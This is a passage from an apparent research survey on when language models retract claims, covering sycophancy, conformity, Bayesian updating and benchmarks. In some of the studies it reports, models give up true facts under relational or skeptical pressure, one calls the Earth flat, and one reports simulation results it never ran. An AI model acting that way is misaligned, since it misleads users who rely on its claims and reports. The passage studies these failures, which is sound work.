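People aren't a perfect standard either. Singh and colleagues cite a 1977 paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson as evidence that people often make up explanations of their own behavior without realizing it. If these explanations come from general ideas about why people do things, an outsider with the same ideas should give similar explanations.

CHIVE found what looks like an example of this. Qwen3-8B had to pick shows from a list of 14 and always included *Phineas and Ferb*. In its written reasoning, the model gave the reason most people would have guessed, that the show was a big hit. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 answers.

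Later research on people's self-knowledge is more favorable. Plunkett and colleagues describe mixed findings, with some studies showing that people report their decision weights accurately. The highest correlation so far is about 0.80, close to what the trained models achieved. Part of such a correlation could come from general knowledge, since most home buyers want more space and less noise.

Research on political attitudes comes closer to testing retraction conditions. *When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025) describes two large online studies that used language models to elicit an attitude each participant held strongly and a belief they called central to it. Each participant then read a factual argument against that belief, an argument against another relevant belief they had not mentioned, or an unrelated text. Both arguments weakened the beliefs they targeted, and the effect was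 still there a week later. But attitudes changed more, and for longer, when the argument targeted the belief participants had called central.

A test of a model's refutation conditions needs this same comparison between named and unnamed evidence. On average, people did what their answers implied. This doesn't prove that they had privileged access to their own minds, because a close friend might have picked the same belief. They may also have felt obliged to change their view once someone had rebutted a belief they had just called central.

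### Training models on their own retractions

Developers could adapt CHIVE to refutation conditions fairly directly. They would test in new chats whether a model retracts each of many claims, then train the model on questions such as "Would you withdraw this claim if sales in the other four countries had fallen by 9 percent?" Karvonen and colleagues spent about $26,000 on the 28,330 investigations used to train the small model, so the cost would be modest for a large company.

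Judging by their results, the model would learn to answer about as well as a strong outside observer. That would help an owner who can't run hundreds of chats to find out whether a condition would change the model's answer. The training probably wouldn't make the model good at proposing conditions, but developers could have it propose several, ask it yes or no whether each would change its answer, and discard those it judges wouldn't.

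Training a model to state thresholds would require different data. Karvonen and colleagues left out edits with intermediate effects, but a threshold lies where a finding changes the model's answer in some chats and not in others.

Li and colleagues mention the reverse approach of training a model to behave as its explanations describe. If a model were trained to withdraw a claim whenever its stated condition is met, its conditions would predict when it withdraws claims, even if it knew nothing about itself. But it would also give up a sound claim when a foolish condition was met, so developers would have to reward it for choosing conditions that bear on the claim.

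## What models do when contrary evidence arrives

Suppose the figures for the other four countries show a fall of 9 percent, while the server logs and delivery records are normal. To respond well, the model has to recognize that the figures count against its claim about the redesign, lower its confidence by a suitable amount, and change that claim rather than some other belief, such as its trust in the sales records. Researchers have mostly studied these abilities in separate experiments, and a model can have one without the others.

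### Recognizing contrary evidence

Most everyday conclusions are defeasible, meaning they are reasonable until further information undermines them. *Belief Revision* (2024) gave models two premises from which it follows that a student will study late in the library. It then added a premise that casts doubt on this conclusion to see whether the models would withdraw it. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) generated longer conversations of this kind and asked the models how each new fact affected the conclusion.

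In a simplified example, a model reads that a Zibber is a tool and that tools are generally made of titanium, so it should conclude that the Zibber is made of titanium. It then reads that the Zibber is an exception to the rule. The model has to answer again whether the Zibber is made of titanium (yes, no or unknown), and then whether the new information strengthened that conclusion, weakened it or had no effect. The invented word keeps the model from relying on facts about real tools, and a formal procedure determines the right answers. The actual conversations use chains of 5 to 20 properties.

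To measure confirmation bias, the researchers took the cases in which a model's previous answer was yes. They compared how often it answered correctly after a fact that supported the conclusion and after a fact that defeated it. These are the results for six of the ten model setups:

| Model | Right after supporting evidence | Right after contrary evidence | Called the contrary evidence weakening | Ended with its first answer although the right answer had changed |
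|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97% | 4% | 64% | 43% |
| GPT-5-mini | 87% | 20% | 95% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 15% | 85% | 19% |
| Qwen3-32B | 98% | 31% | 80% | 48% |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 88% | 87% | 71% | 3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99% | 91% | 97% | 5% |

GPT-5-mini nearly always said that the contrary fact weakened the conclusion, but it gave the right new answer only a fifth of the time. Sadhu and colleagues report that several models affirmed a conclusion and said in the same turn that the evidence weakened it. This is the closest published measurement to a model stating a refutation condition and then ignoring it. The model judges that a finding it has just read counts against a conclusion, so the experimenters can check whether its answer about the conclusion agrees with that judgment. The main differences are that the model did not choose the finding and judged it only after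 reading it.

The split may be smaller than it looks. The researchers describe the correct revision as a change from yes to no. But when an exception breaks one link in a long chain of rules, the conclusion loses its support without becoming false, so "unknown" is a sensible reply. Many of GPT-5-mini's failures may have been replies of this kind, since it ended with its first answer in only 2 percent of the cases where the right answer had changed. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-32B without reasoning ended with their first answer in more than 40 percent of such cases, which is harder to excuse.

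The failures also depend on the type of problem. In another set of conversations, a property passes down a hierarchy of categories unless something blocks it. GPT-5-mini answered correctly after contrary evidence in 99.7 percent of these conversations, and GPT-5.1 in 71 percent. GPT-5.1 was therefore able to change a yes to a no, at least on this type of problem.

The models answered the question about the conclusion first, which might have affected how they judged the evidence. The researchers therefore reversed the order for six models, which did not include GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 or Llama 3.1 70B. Gemma 4 31B then called 26 percent of the contrary facts weakening, down from 97 percent, and Qwen3-32B called 41 percent weakening, down from 80 percent. Answering the question about the conclusion first had apparently helped both models label the evidence, perhaps because it made them work through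 the rules.

The reversed order is the better comparison for refutation conditions, because people state a condition before they decide what to do about the claim. In that order, confirmation bias was about the same or worse in all six models. Qwen3-32B's gap between supporting and contrary evidence grew from 67 to 82 points. Gemma 4 31B's gap stayed at about 8 points, so it apparently kept revising its conclusions while mislabeling most of the evidence that led to the revisions. A model's label for a piece of evidence can therefore be a poor guide to whether it will revise its conclusion or keep it.

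With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B's gap almost disappeared in the standard order. That is encouraging for current chatbots, most of which can reason before they answer. But GPT-5-mini, also a reasoning model, had one of the largest gaps, although its "unknown" replies may account for part of it.

### How far the answer moves

A model that recognizes contrary evidence may still change its opinion too little or too much. One way to check is to compare the change with what the model's own probabilities imply. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) did this for models that had only been pretrained, in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* In one example, the model assigns probabilities to two endings of a sentence about someone's favorite author, "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen". The evidence is a sentence in which the same person says they prefer social observers.

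If c₁ and c₂ are the two authors and x is the evidence, the researchers compare

expected update = log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

with

observed update = log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)].

The expected update is the log of the likelihood ratio, calculated from how probable the model finds the evidence sentence after each of the two authors' names. The observed update is the change in the log-odds between the two names when the evidence comes first. Under Bayes' rule, the two updates are equal. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between them over 6,460 combinations of evidence, earlier text and pairs of answers.

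The coefficient was positive for every model and rose with size, with a correlation of 0.91 between the coefficient and the logarithm of the number of parameters. It ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 for the largest model tested, a Qwen 2.5 model with nearly 15 billion parameters. The same Qwen model's updates went in the direction expected by its own standards 76 percent of the time.

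Every model also updated too little on average. The slope of observed on expected updates was 0.48 for the Qwen model, so evidence that should have multiplied the odds by 10 multiplied them by about 3. This may partly be an artifact, because the slope was lower when the model assigned the evidence sentences very low probability, and random error in the expected updates would also lower it. These models were small, had not been trained as assistants, and were continuing someone else's remarks about books, so the result is weak evidence of how firmly a chatbot holds its own claims.

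Igoe and colleagues compared models' updates with the truth and found the opposite problem. Their benchmark, EDB-Bio, contains 96,000 hypotheses from real data about how drugs affect genes in cancer cells, which genes those cells need to survive, and which genetic variants go with which human traits. A typical hypothesis is that a particular drug lowers the activity of a particular gene in one type of cell. The model reads up to 16 results from related experiments, such as tests of the drug on other cells. The researchers hold back the experiment that tests the hypothesis directly and use it to decide whether the hypothesis is true.

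The calibration slope, β, is the change in the log-odds that a hypothesis is true per unit of change in the model's own log-odds. A slope of 1 means that the model's updates are the right size, and a lower slope means that they are too large. Qwen3 without reasoning had a slope of 0.13. When evidence led it to raise its odds on a hypothesis tenfold, the actual odds that the hypothesis was true were only about 1.35 times what they were when evidence left its odds unchanged. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned at length before answering, also overreacted, but less.

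The researchers trained versions of Qwen3, which they call Ibis0, by rewarding accurate probabilities. The best version reached a slope of 0.89. Another made more accurate forecasts overall but had a slope of only 0.41. Good forecasts alone therefore don't show that a model responds to each new finding by the right amount.

A model can update less than its own probability estimates warrant and still update too much. Suppose a model judges a finding to be 100 times more probable under one hypothesis than under its rival, when the true ratio is 2. If it then changes its odds by a factor of 10, it has underreacted by the measure of Imran and colleagues and overreacted by that of Igoe and colleagues. A shop owner should care more about the second measure, because a model that overreacts may drop a claim that still deserves some confidence.

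A model's response to a contrary result can also depend on which other results it reads and in what order. If a model's probabilities behaved like consistent beliefs, a supporting and a contrary result together would change its log-odds by the sum of their separate effects. For Qwen3 without reasoning, the joint effect differed from that sum by 7.5 decibans, a factor of nearly 6 in the odds. Training reduced the difference to less than 1 deciban in the versions of Ibis0 that state a probability in words. Some models also gave more weight to results they read earlier, and reasoning reduced this bias. A retraction condition that names one finding may therefore fail to predict how the model responds when that finding arrives with a supporting one.

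Models can also misjudge which evidence is relevant. In the drug experiments, biologists ranked results from other drugs that work by the same mechanism as quite informative, but every model gave these results less weight than the ranking implied. Claude Opus 5 preferred genome-wide summaries to specific measurements, although the summaries bear only indirectly on the hypothesis.

### What reasoning can repair

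Some of these errors are in calculation. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested for such errors in an invented world of proteins. The model receives the starting probability of each of eight protein classes, a full description of how each class behaves in six possible experiments, and the results so far. It then has to state the updated probability of each class, which can be calculated from this information using Bayes' rule.

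Without reasoning, all five models in the study drifted far from the right answers after a few experiments. By the end, they gave the true class at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal reasoner that also chose its own experiments. With reasoning, the newer models came very close to the exact answers. In a harder version that required a computer simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results from simulations it had not run. When Filbry and colleagues let it run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal reasoner.

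The protein world supplies every likelihood, but the shop owner has to estimate how often sales would fall in the other four countries if the redesign had caused the drop. Reasoning does not make such estimates accurate, which may be why models that reasoned still overreacted to the biology results. The owner can get the arithmetic right by asking the model to write down the likelihoods and calculate with them, and can then question the likelihoods.

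It is better to ask for related probabilities in one chat. Filbry and colleagues also asked models for the probabilities of related future events, such as a film scoring above one threshold and above a higher one. When they asked in separate chats, the answers usually broke basic rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios. In a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in about 10 percent of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one of 30. If a model seems to violate Bayes' rule across several chats, the cause may therefore be variation between chats rather than a failure to understand the rule.

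Models' responses also vary with wording. As described earlier, Jhang found that most models updated less when the new information was introduced with "someone said". A smaller update is sensible, since an unnamed person may be wrong. But in many of the setups the wording also made models more likely to update in the wrong direction, so that a fact that should have weakened a hypothesis strengthened it. Doubt about a source hardly justifies that, unless the source tends to say the opposite of what is true.

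Still, all 15 of Jhang's model setups moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 percentage points. The human annotations give only the direction of each change, so the experiment doesn't show whether the changes were too large or too small.

### Which belief gives way

As Duhem argued, a failed prediction does not show which of the beliefs behind it is wrong. Kim and Thorne (2024) made an early attempt in *Epistemology of Language Models* to find out which kind of belief a model gives up. They paired each of 1,709 general facts, mostly from school science, with an observation that conflicts with it, such as "I observed a young amphibian living on land instead of in water."

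In one task, the model had to choose the better explanation of an observation that contradicted a general fact. It could either deny the fact or cite a special circumstance, such as a shortage of food in the water. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, kept the general fact 79.5 percent of the time. In another task, the model had to revise either the general fact or a statement that no special circumstance or mistake was involved. GPT-4 kept the general fact only 15.6 percent of the time. For example, when the observation was that the kidney is not in the abdomen, it chose to revise the anatomical fact rather than the statement that nobody had made a mistake.

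Five people also did the revision task, and three of them protected the general fact more than half the time. The other two did so less often, but more often than GPT-4. Kim and Thorne conclude that the models did not consistently treat general knowledge as harder to give up than other beliefs. But the two tasks offer almost the same choice in different words, so GPT-4's reversal may mostly reflect the wording. To protect the general fact in the revision task, a model has to reject a sentence that begins "There are no". The general fact is the obvious sentence to reject because it directly contradicts the observation.

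The models in that study are long out of date, but their sensitivity to wording is still a useful warning. "Which of your assumptions is wrong?" and "What best explains these figures?" ask for nearly the same judgment about the shop. If a model blames the courier when asked the first question and the redesign when asked the second, the owner can learn little about the evidence from its choice.

Suppose a model accepts that courier parcels arrive within two days and that a certain order went by courier, and then learns that the order took a week. It can give up the rule or doubt that the order went by courier. Jhang describes a 2026 study in which Vasileiou and colleagues gave everyday scenarios of this type to people and to three leading models. The models revised the rule about as often as people did, but unlike people, they almost never went on to revise related beliefs.

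If the owner's model retracts the claim that the redesign caused sales to fall, it should also become less confident that bringing back the old page will restore them. A model that revises only the sentence it was asked about could still recommend the old page because of the claim it withdrew. An experimenter who counts only withdrawals would score this as a success. The experimenter should also ask about one or two consequences of the claim, and about an unrelated belief that should stay the same.

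Models can also drop a correct claim because of evidence that only appears to contradict it. *EvoBelief* (2026) describes a software agent that learns the rules of a simulated world from experience. In one task, the agent found the correct rule for which nutrients make a plant grow, then dropped it after a plant failed to grow. Growth also requires a seed in the soil, and the agent could not see whether there was one. The developers changed the system so that a missing plant counts against a rule only after the agent has planted a seed and waited long enough.

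Before the change, the agent accepted a refutation without checking an auxiliary assumption.

### Predicting a revision without asking the model

A model's account of what would change its answer is often unreliable, and so is its stated confidence. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a Qwen3 model on 995 factual questions that it had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Its accuracy fell to 33.8 percent when misleading material came before the question. For example, the model had always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it changed its answer when other speakers in the chat agreed on Jacob Palis.

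The researchers suggest looking at how well the model answers related questions, for instance about Viana's career. Their neighbor-consistency score is

score = p₀ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m),

where p₀ is the share of correct answers to the main question and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for m related questions. If a model always gets the main question right and answers two related questions correctly 90 and 40 percent of the time, its score is √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.6. Repeated sampling of the main question alone would have given it a perfect 1.

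Among questions that the models always answered correctly at first, they kept more of their correct answers on those with high scores. Xu and colleagues compared the top and bottom 35 percent of questions by score in one set of tests. Qwen3's accuracy fell by 17.6 points on the high-scoring questions and by 28.8 points on the low-scoring ones, and three other models showed a similar difference. The score therefore helps to predict which answers a model will keep, although many high-scoring answers changed too.

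All the interference in these tests pointed to a wrong answer, so a good model should have resisted it. The tests do not show whether models with high scores are also slow to accept sound evidence against a false belief. This matters because a consistent set of mistakes might be as hard to dislodge as a consistent set of facts. Calculating the score also requires related questions with known answers, and the owner has few of those about why sales fell. The owner could still check whether the model's answers about refunds, abandoned purchases and the timing of the fall are compatible.

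Another possible predictor is the amount of evidence behind an answer. Someone who has seen 64 coin tosses should move less after 16 new ones than someone who has seen 8. Li and colleagues, whose coin experiments showed that matching estimates can respond differently to the same tosses, turn this into a measurement. They vary the share of heads in the old evidence, π, and in the new evidence, κ, and fit

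new estimate = c + a × π + S × κ.

Here a is how much of the old evidence remains in the estimate, and S is how much the new evidence contributes. With m new tosses, the weight of the old belief is w = m × a / S. For an ideal reasoner who had seen 64 tosses before the new ones, w is 64.

Suppose 64 old tosses were 50 percent heads and 16 new ones are 25 percent heads. The estimate of heads should move to about 45 percent. A model that counts the old tosses as only 9 would move to 34 percent, and one that counts them as 151 would move to just under 48 percent. Those were the lowest and highest weights measured across nine models without reasoning when the 64 tosses were summarized. When the tosses were listed one by one, the weights ranged from 20 to 53. Models with nearly 400 billion parameters came no closer to 64 than models with 8 billion.

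The amount of evidence was thus a poor predictor for these models, because the form of the evidence and the wording of the question mattered so much. Form also affected the response to new evidence in several models, where 16 new tosses moved the estimate about twice as far when the text gave them as a count as when it listed them. An owner who pastes in a one-line summary of the four countries' sales may therefore get a different response from one who pastes in the weekly figures.

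This changed when three of the models reasoned first and wrote out the counts. They then gave 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67, whether they saw the summary or the record. If they miscounted, they used the wrong total. Among recent commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55 to 73 percent of the weight it gave the record. It therefore makes sense to have a model list the evidence for its claim before it reads the evidence against it. The owner can also see from the list what the new figures have to outweigh, though few business questions can be settled by counting.

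Neither study compared its measure with the model's own forecast of what would change its answer, so neither shows directly which predicts revisions better. A more direct approach is to show the model possible evidence and record how it responds. Igoe and colleagues used a similar procedure, described earlier, to choose experiments. For each candidate experiment, a second model wrote one result that supported the hypothesis that experiment tested and one that did not. Ibis0 then gave its probability for the main hypothesis after each imagined result, and the procedure selected the experiment with the most expected information.

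Its first choices were about 2.5 times as informative as those of the best prompted model, and it needed 30 to 40 percent fewer experiments than random selection to reach the same confidence in the right answer. The advantage over prompting came mainly from the two genetics datasets. The best prompted models did about as well in the drug experiments.

The procedure presents Ibis0 with an imagined result in the same format as a real one and records the new probability. It doesn't include a question about what would change that probability. Each candidate takes three calls to Ibis0 and two to the second model. An owner could adapt this to non-numerical findings. A second model would write a dozen possible reports, such as a gap in the server logs or a competitor's launch in the six countries, and the owner would paste each one into a new chat that contains the redesign claim. The reports that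 make the model withdraw the claim are its retraction conditions, though there may be others that the second model didn't generate.

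## When models give up claims that have not been refuted

An owner can paste imagined reports into new chats to find out which reports make the model withdraw its claim, but this is of little use if the model would also have withdrawn it without a report. Suppose two models both drop the redesign claim in 90 percent of chats after reading that orders fell by 9 percent in the other four countries. When the owner only complains that it probably wasn't the page, the first model drops the claim in 10 percent of chats and the second in 80 percent. A colleague thinks the owner is equally likely to paste in the figures or just complain, and then hears that the model has dropped the claim. The probability that the owner pasted in the figures is now 90 percent with the first model, but only 53 percent with the second.

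Sycophancy is the best-known reason models retract claims that have not been refuted. A model may also retract a claim because of a clever argument that is irrelevant to whether the claim is true.

### Arguing a model out of basic facts

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk models out of five facts: the Earth is round, the Moon landings happened, evolution is true, Madrid is the capital of Spain, and 2 + 2 = 4. Each dialogue began with a user denying one of these facts, and the models firmly rejected the denial. The user then tried up to 20 prompts of four kinds, none of which contained evidence about the fact itself.

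| Kind of prompt | What the user does |
|---|---|
| Epistemic | Argues that the model only repeats its training data and cannot check it |
| Relational | Asks the model, as a friend or partner, to trust the user over anonymous texts |
| Concession exploitation | Takes something the model admitted earlier and demands that it apply the same standard to the fact |
| Meta-argumentative | Describes the model's habits of arguing instead of answering its arguments |

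The researchers counted a model as giving up a claim if it endorsed the false statement or openly suspended judgment. They did not count answers that admitted uncertainty but still affirmed the fact, or answers framed as hypothetical.

The researchers first tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4. Appeals to friendship and trust were enough to make all eight give in. In one chat, a user asked a DeepSeek model to stop hiding behind its training data and take a risk "just between us", and the model agreed that the Earth is flat. Some of the eight successors tested in February 2026, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, rejected these appeals and pointed out the contradictions the user was trying to create. But the researchers eventually got all eight successors to concede or suspend judgment too. Typically, a model first granted that its confidence was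 only a product of its training data, then applied this to the fact under discussion, and finally withdrew its claim. The most resistant models gave in after the user described how they were arguing.

Sokol and colleagues treat a core belief as one that many other beliefs depend on, much as in Quine's account of knowledge. They expect people to protect such a belief even when they can't answer an argument against it. The models instead defended their beliefs while they had rebuttals and gave them up when they ran out, so the researchers conclude that for current models it is "argument all the way down". None of the models that gave up a fact tried maintaining that it was true while admitting that they couldn't answer the argument.

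The study shows that these failures can happen, but not how often. A model counted as giving way if it did so in at least one of five runs. If a model had a one in ten chance of giving way in each independent run, it would be counted 41 percent of the time. The researchers did not test people with the same dialogues. They also did not test ordinary beliefs for comparison, so models may still be less likely to give up arithmetic than the name of a minor river.

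Some of the models may have been playing along, since one prompt demanded the false statement with "no caveats". A tester could check by asking the model, later in the same chat, for the shortest flight from Santiago to Sydney. If it plans the route on a globe, it has changed only what it says about the Earth's shape. Either way, a shop owner who reads that the model has withdrawn its claim would be misled.

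### Whether giving way is a fault

Losing an argument is often a good reason to become less confident. If the owner points out that figures from six countries cannot separate the effect of the redesign from that of a slow season, the model should lower its confidence even though it has received no new data, because the objection is sound and concerns the claim itself.

How far it should give way depends on how well supported the claim was. Suppose an argument's premises together imply that a claim is false. Then the premises can all be true only if the claim is false, so

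P(all the premises) ≤ P(the claim is false).

If a model is 80 percent confident in the redesign claim, it can give the premises of an opposing argument a joint probability of up to 20 percent. If they seem more likely than that, it has to lower its confidence in the claim or reexamine the premises. For "2 + 2 = 4", the limit is practically zero. A model can therefore conclude that an argument against that claim has a false premise without identifying which one, just as Duhem's physicist knows that some assumption has failed.

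The skeptical argument in the dialogues is weaker still, because it does not imply that any of the five facts is false. A model would have learned from text whether the Earth was round or flat, so the fact that it did has a likelihood ratio of one. People also learn most of their geography from sources they can't check. If the argument worked, it would be a reason to suspend judgment about nearly everything, including what the user says about the model's training, but not a reason to assert that the Earth is flat.

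A model can therefore concede that it can't independently check its sources, but it shouldn't withdraw a particular fact because of that concession. Suspending judgment is a smaller error than endorsing the opposite claim, although Sokol and colleagues count both as giving way. Either error makes refutation conditions less useful, because the model's withdrawal of a claim then depends partly on how well the user argues.

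### What a model does with its own earlier answer

In the latitude experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer far more readily when that answer was hidden from it. In that condition, it also took little advice to make the model switch. An ideal reasoner should switch to the adviser's option only if its confidence in its own answer is lower than the adviser's stated accuracy.

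| Adviser's stated accuracy | An ideal reasoner switches if its confidence is below | Gemma usually switched if its confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | never switches | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser who is right half the time on a two-option question is no better than a coin toss, yet the model usually took that advice unless it was more than 77 percent confident in its own answer. Some of the switches would have happened without any advice, because the model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. But this variation does not explain why the model followed an adviser who was right 70 percent of the time when it was 95 percent confident in its own answer.

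When the answer was visible, the model kept it because the answer was its own. When researchers repeated the test but said the visible answer came from another model, the first model changed it 33.2 percent of the time, about as often as when the answer was hidden (31.3 percent).

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, found the same effect in moral dilemmas, though it is weaker in newer models. They had models rate each dilemma on a seven-point scale, then planted a rating that the model had not favored. GPT-4o preferred the planted rating 91 percent of the time when it was described as the model's own previous answer, compared with 44 percent when it was attributed to the user and 17 percent when it was attributed to another AI. Five mostly newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, preferred a rating presented as their own only 12 to 42 percent of the time. Much of the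 effect came from the word "your". GPT-4o adopted the planted rating 80.6 percent of the time after "Note that your previous answer was", and 13.3 percent of the time without "your".

Neither study included refutation conditions, but both are relevant when an owner later writes in the same chat, "you said you would withdraw this if orders fell by 6 percent". Presenting the condition as the model's own may make the model more likely to withdraw the claim, while seeing the claim in the chat makes the model more likely to keep it. To find out how the model responds to the figures alone, the owner can open a new chat and attribute the claim to a consultant.

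### Long conversations and long documents

A model can also change its position gradually, without one identifiable reason. The 54.7 percent shift that Geng and colleagues measured in GPT-5's stated positions came after ten rounds of debate with another model. Half of the questions were moral dilemmas, and half were requests that one model had accepted and the other had refused. When the other model was instead told to persuade GPT-5 with relevant facts, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 72.7 percent of cases. These questions have no agreed answers, so the changes were not necessarily mistakes, but they show that GPT-5's initial stated position was a poor guide to its position at the end of a long exchange.

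The model's actions changed less often, in 43.3 percent of cases after the factual persuasion. Most changes in stated position came in the first few rounds, while changes in behavior became more common as the conversation went on. An owner who asks early whether the model still blames the redesign may therefore be told that it doesn't, even though it is still editing the shop's site as if it did.

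Reading had smaller effects. Grok 4 changed its stated position on 27.2 percent of political questions after reading long political texts, and GPT-5 did so on 13.5 percent. To test whether the models were responding to relevant passages, the researchers blanked out up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each question. This did not consistently reduce the shifts in the two models they tested. Their method of finding related sentences may have missed some important ones. If it found them all, the general slant of a text can change a model's answer even without the parts that bear on the question, and nobody would think to list that slant as a condition for retracting a claim.

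Short arguments can be just as effective. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) asked nine models, all now superseded, neutrally worded questions about public controversies and added arguments written by people. Given only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, Llama 3.1 405B opposed the law every time. With one argument in favor added, it opposed the law only 6.7 percent of the time. The single argument may have allowed the model to return to a view it already favored. For four models, one-sided arguments on some issues had the opposite of their intended effect. Arguments against banning TikTok, for example, made Llama 3.1 8B more likely to support a ban, by 12.2 points.

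### Separating sycophancy from evidence

Atwell and colleagues developed BASIL, which measures sycophancy as how much more a model shifts its probability estimate in response to the user's opinion than in response to another person's. They applied it to questions without certain answers, such as how a negotiation would end or whether an action was moral. The table shows where three models' average shifts would move a starting probability of 50 percent.

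| Model | No opinion | Another person agrees with the outcome | The user agrees with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50% | 48% | 63% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50% | 58% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 52% | 54% |

Comparing only the first and last columns would make the whole 10-point shift in GPT-4o mini look like sycophancy. But 8 of those points also appear when the opinion is someone else's, so only 2 depend on it being the user's. For Llama 3.2 3B, the whole shift depends on the opinion being the user's. The 8 points may not be a rational response, though. Atwell and colleagues expected that mentioning only one person's opinion would hint at what the user thinks, so the difference between someone else's opinion and the user's probably understates sycophancy.

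They also trained a very small Llama model on its own most consistent updates. The model learned to treat the user and another person alike, mostly by giving way to both. Its extra shift toward the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12 in log-odds, but its shift toward the other person's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66.

### Standing up to a group

Stronger models are often better at holding their position. In another experiment, Wang and Koch had a model rate a moral dilemma, read arguments from three other instances of the same model, and rate it again. They assigned the other instances their positions. Five stronger models, including GPT-4o and Qwen-3.7-Max, became more confident on average in their first rating even when two of the three instances opposed it. Three of these models were more confident when one instance supported their rating and two opposed it than when all three supported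 it. When all three opposed it, the stronger models abandoned their rating 41.5 percent of the time, compared with 91.5 percent for two weaker models.

This is evidence against the view that models simply yield to whoever disagrees. It is less clear that resistance improves with every new generation. Under unanimous opposition, the probability GPT-5.4 gave its first rating fell by 38 points, about the same as for the two weaker models (36 and 39). For the much older GPT-4o, it fell by only 15. Resisting a group also doesn't necessarily show good judgment, since three opponents may have better arguments than one ally.

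Models often give up correct answers to factual questions when a group disagrees with them. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested 23 models with downloadable weights. When a group unanimously gave a wrong answer, the models abandoned their own correct one on 22.8 percent of multiple-choice questions and on 71.0 percent of questions where they had to recall a fact without options. They mostly switched to the group's answer.

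A model that gives in to a majority may still retain its original premise. *Silent Dissent* (2026) measured traces of that premise in models' internal activity after they had given in. In Qwen3.5-4B, which gave in 8 percent of the time, the trace was about as strong as when the majority had agreed with the model. In a Llama model that gave in 90 percent of the time, it was very faint. The researchers present this difference as an observation rather than a firm result, because the comparison uses different questions for different models.

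Whether a model yields may depend more on the type of question than on the type of pressure. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* that yielding depended mostly on how hard the user's claim was to verify and whether the model's safety training covered it. The model family mattered less, and the user's tactic hardly mattered. Most concessions on hard problems came from models that could not reliably solve them. With maximum reasoning, the rates at which the two models tested on deep puzzles adopted the user's wrong answers fell from 19.2 and 12.5 percent to zero. But a puzzle contains everything needed to check an answer, unlike the sales figures from six countries. Even a model that reasons at length may remain easy to push on the redesign claim until it has the server logs and the other four countries' orders.

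### Too much updating and too little

A model that gives up correct answers too easily can still fail to correct its wrong ones. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that models abandoned correct answers when challenged without a new answer or evidence, but the same models did not correct wrong answers when they were challenged this way or asked again.

Researchers can measure the two errors separately. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses "regressive sycophancy" for a change from a correct to an incorrect answer under pressure, and "progressive sycophancy" for the reverse. In that study, the support for both answers was fabricated, including the citations, so even a model that moved to the correct answer did so for a bad reason. A high rate of such changes would not show that the model responds well to evidence.

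Two errors can also hide each other within one chat. Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma 3 12B's final confidence in its first answer with what Bayes' rule implies:

| First answer | Advice | Final confidence compared with the ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | None | about right |
| Visible | None | 21 points too high |
| Hidden | Opposing | 30 points too low |
| Visible | Opposing | 9 points too high |

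The bottom row is closest to an ordinary conversation, where the model's claim stays on the screen when someone disputes it. The model looks only slightly stubborn there because its attachment to its own answer offsets its overreaction to criticism. If the owner copies the claim into a new chat as someone else's, the attachment should disappear and the overreaction remain. Atwell and colleagues found a similar effect. When models had updated too little on the evidence, sycophancy toward the user's opinion moved their probabilities closer to the consistent answer, which made their reasoning look better than it was.

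Making a model firmer reduces groundless retractions but also makes it more likely to ignore good evidence. Suppose a model withdraws the redesign claim in 60 percent of chats, whether the owner supplies the four-country figures or only complains. Training that lowers both rates to 30 percent would halve the groundless retractions, but the model would then ignore the figures 70 percent of the time instead of 40. In the study of 23 models, methods that helped a model resist a wrong group also made it less likely to accept a correction from a group that was right. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) offers an explanation by treating deference to the user as one case of the general process by which models use new information, with too much weight given to an unsupported assertion. Models do take some account of a source's reliability, since they side with an apparently reliable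 source more often than with a user who contradicts it.

Letting the model reason may avoid the trade-off. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when models had to reply before they could finish reasoning, caving in and correcting a mistake behaved like a single tendency to change the answer, so suppressing one suppressed the other. When models had room for a full reply, the two no longer moved together, and corrections outnumbered cases of caving in. If an owner disputes the redesign claim and demands a one-word answer, that demand may therefore cause the model to cave in, which would make its answer worthless.

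## Research agents: looking for refutation and acting on it

In most of the experiments described so far, people chose the evidence and showed it to the model. A research agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can choose experiments, run them and read the results. The agent can keep a false claim without ignoring any evidence, because it may never run the test that would refute the claim.

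### Looking in the right place

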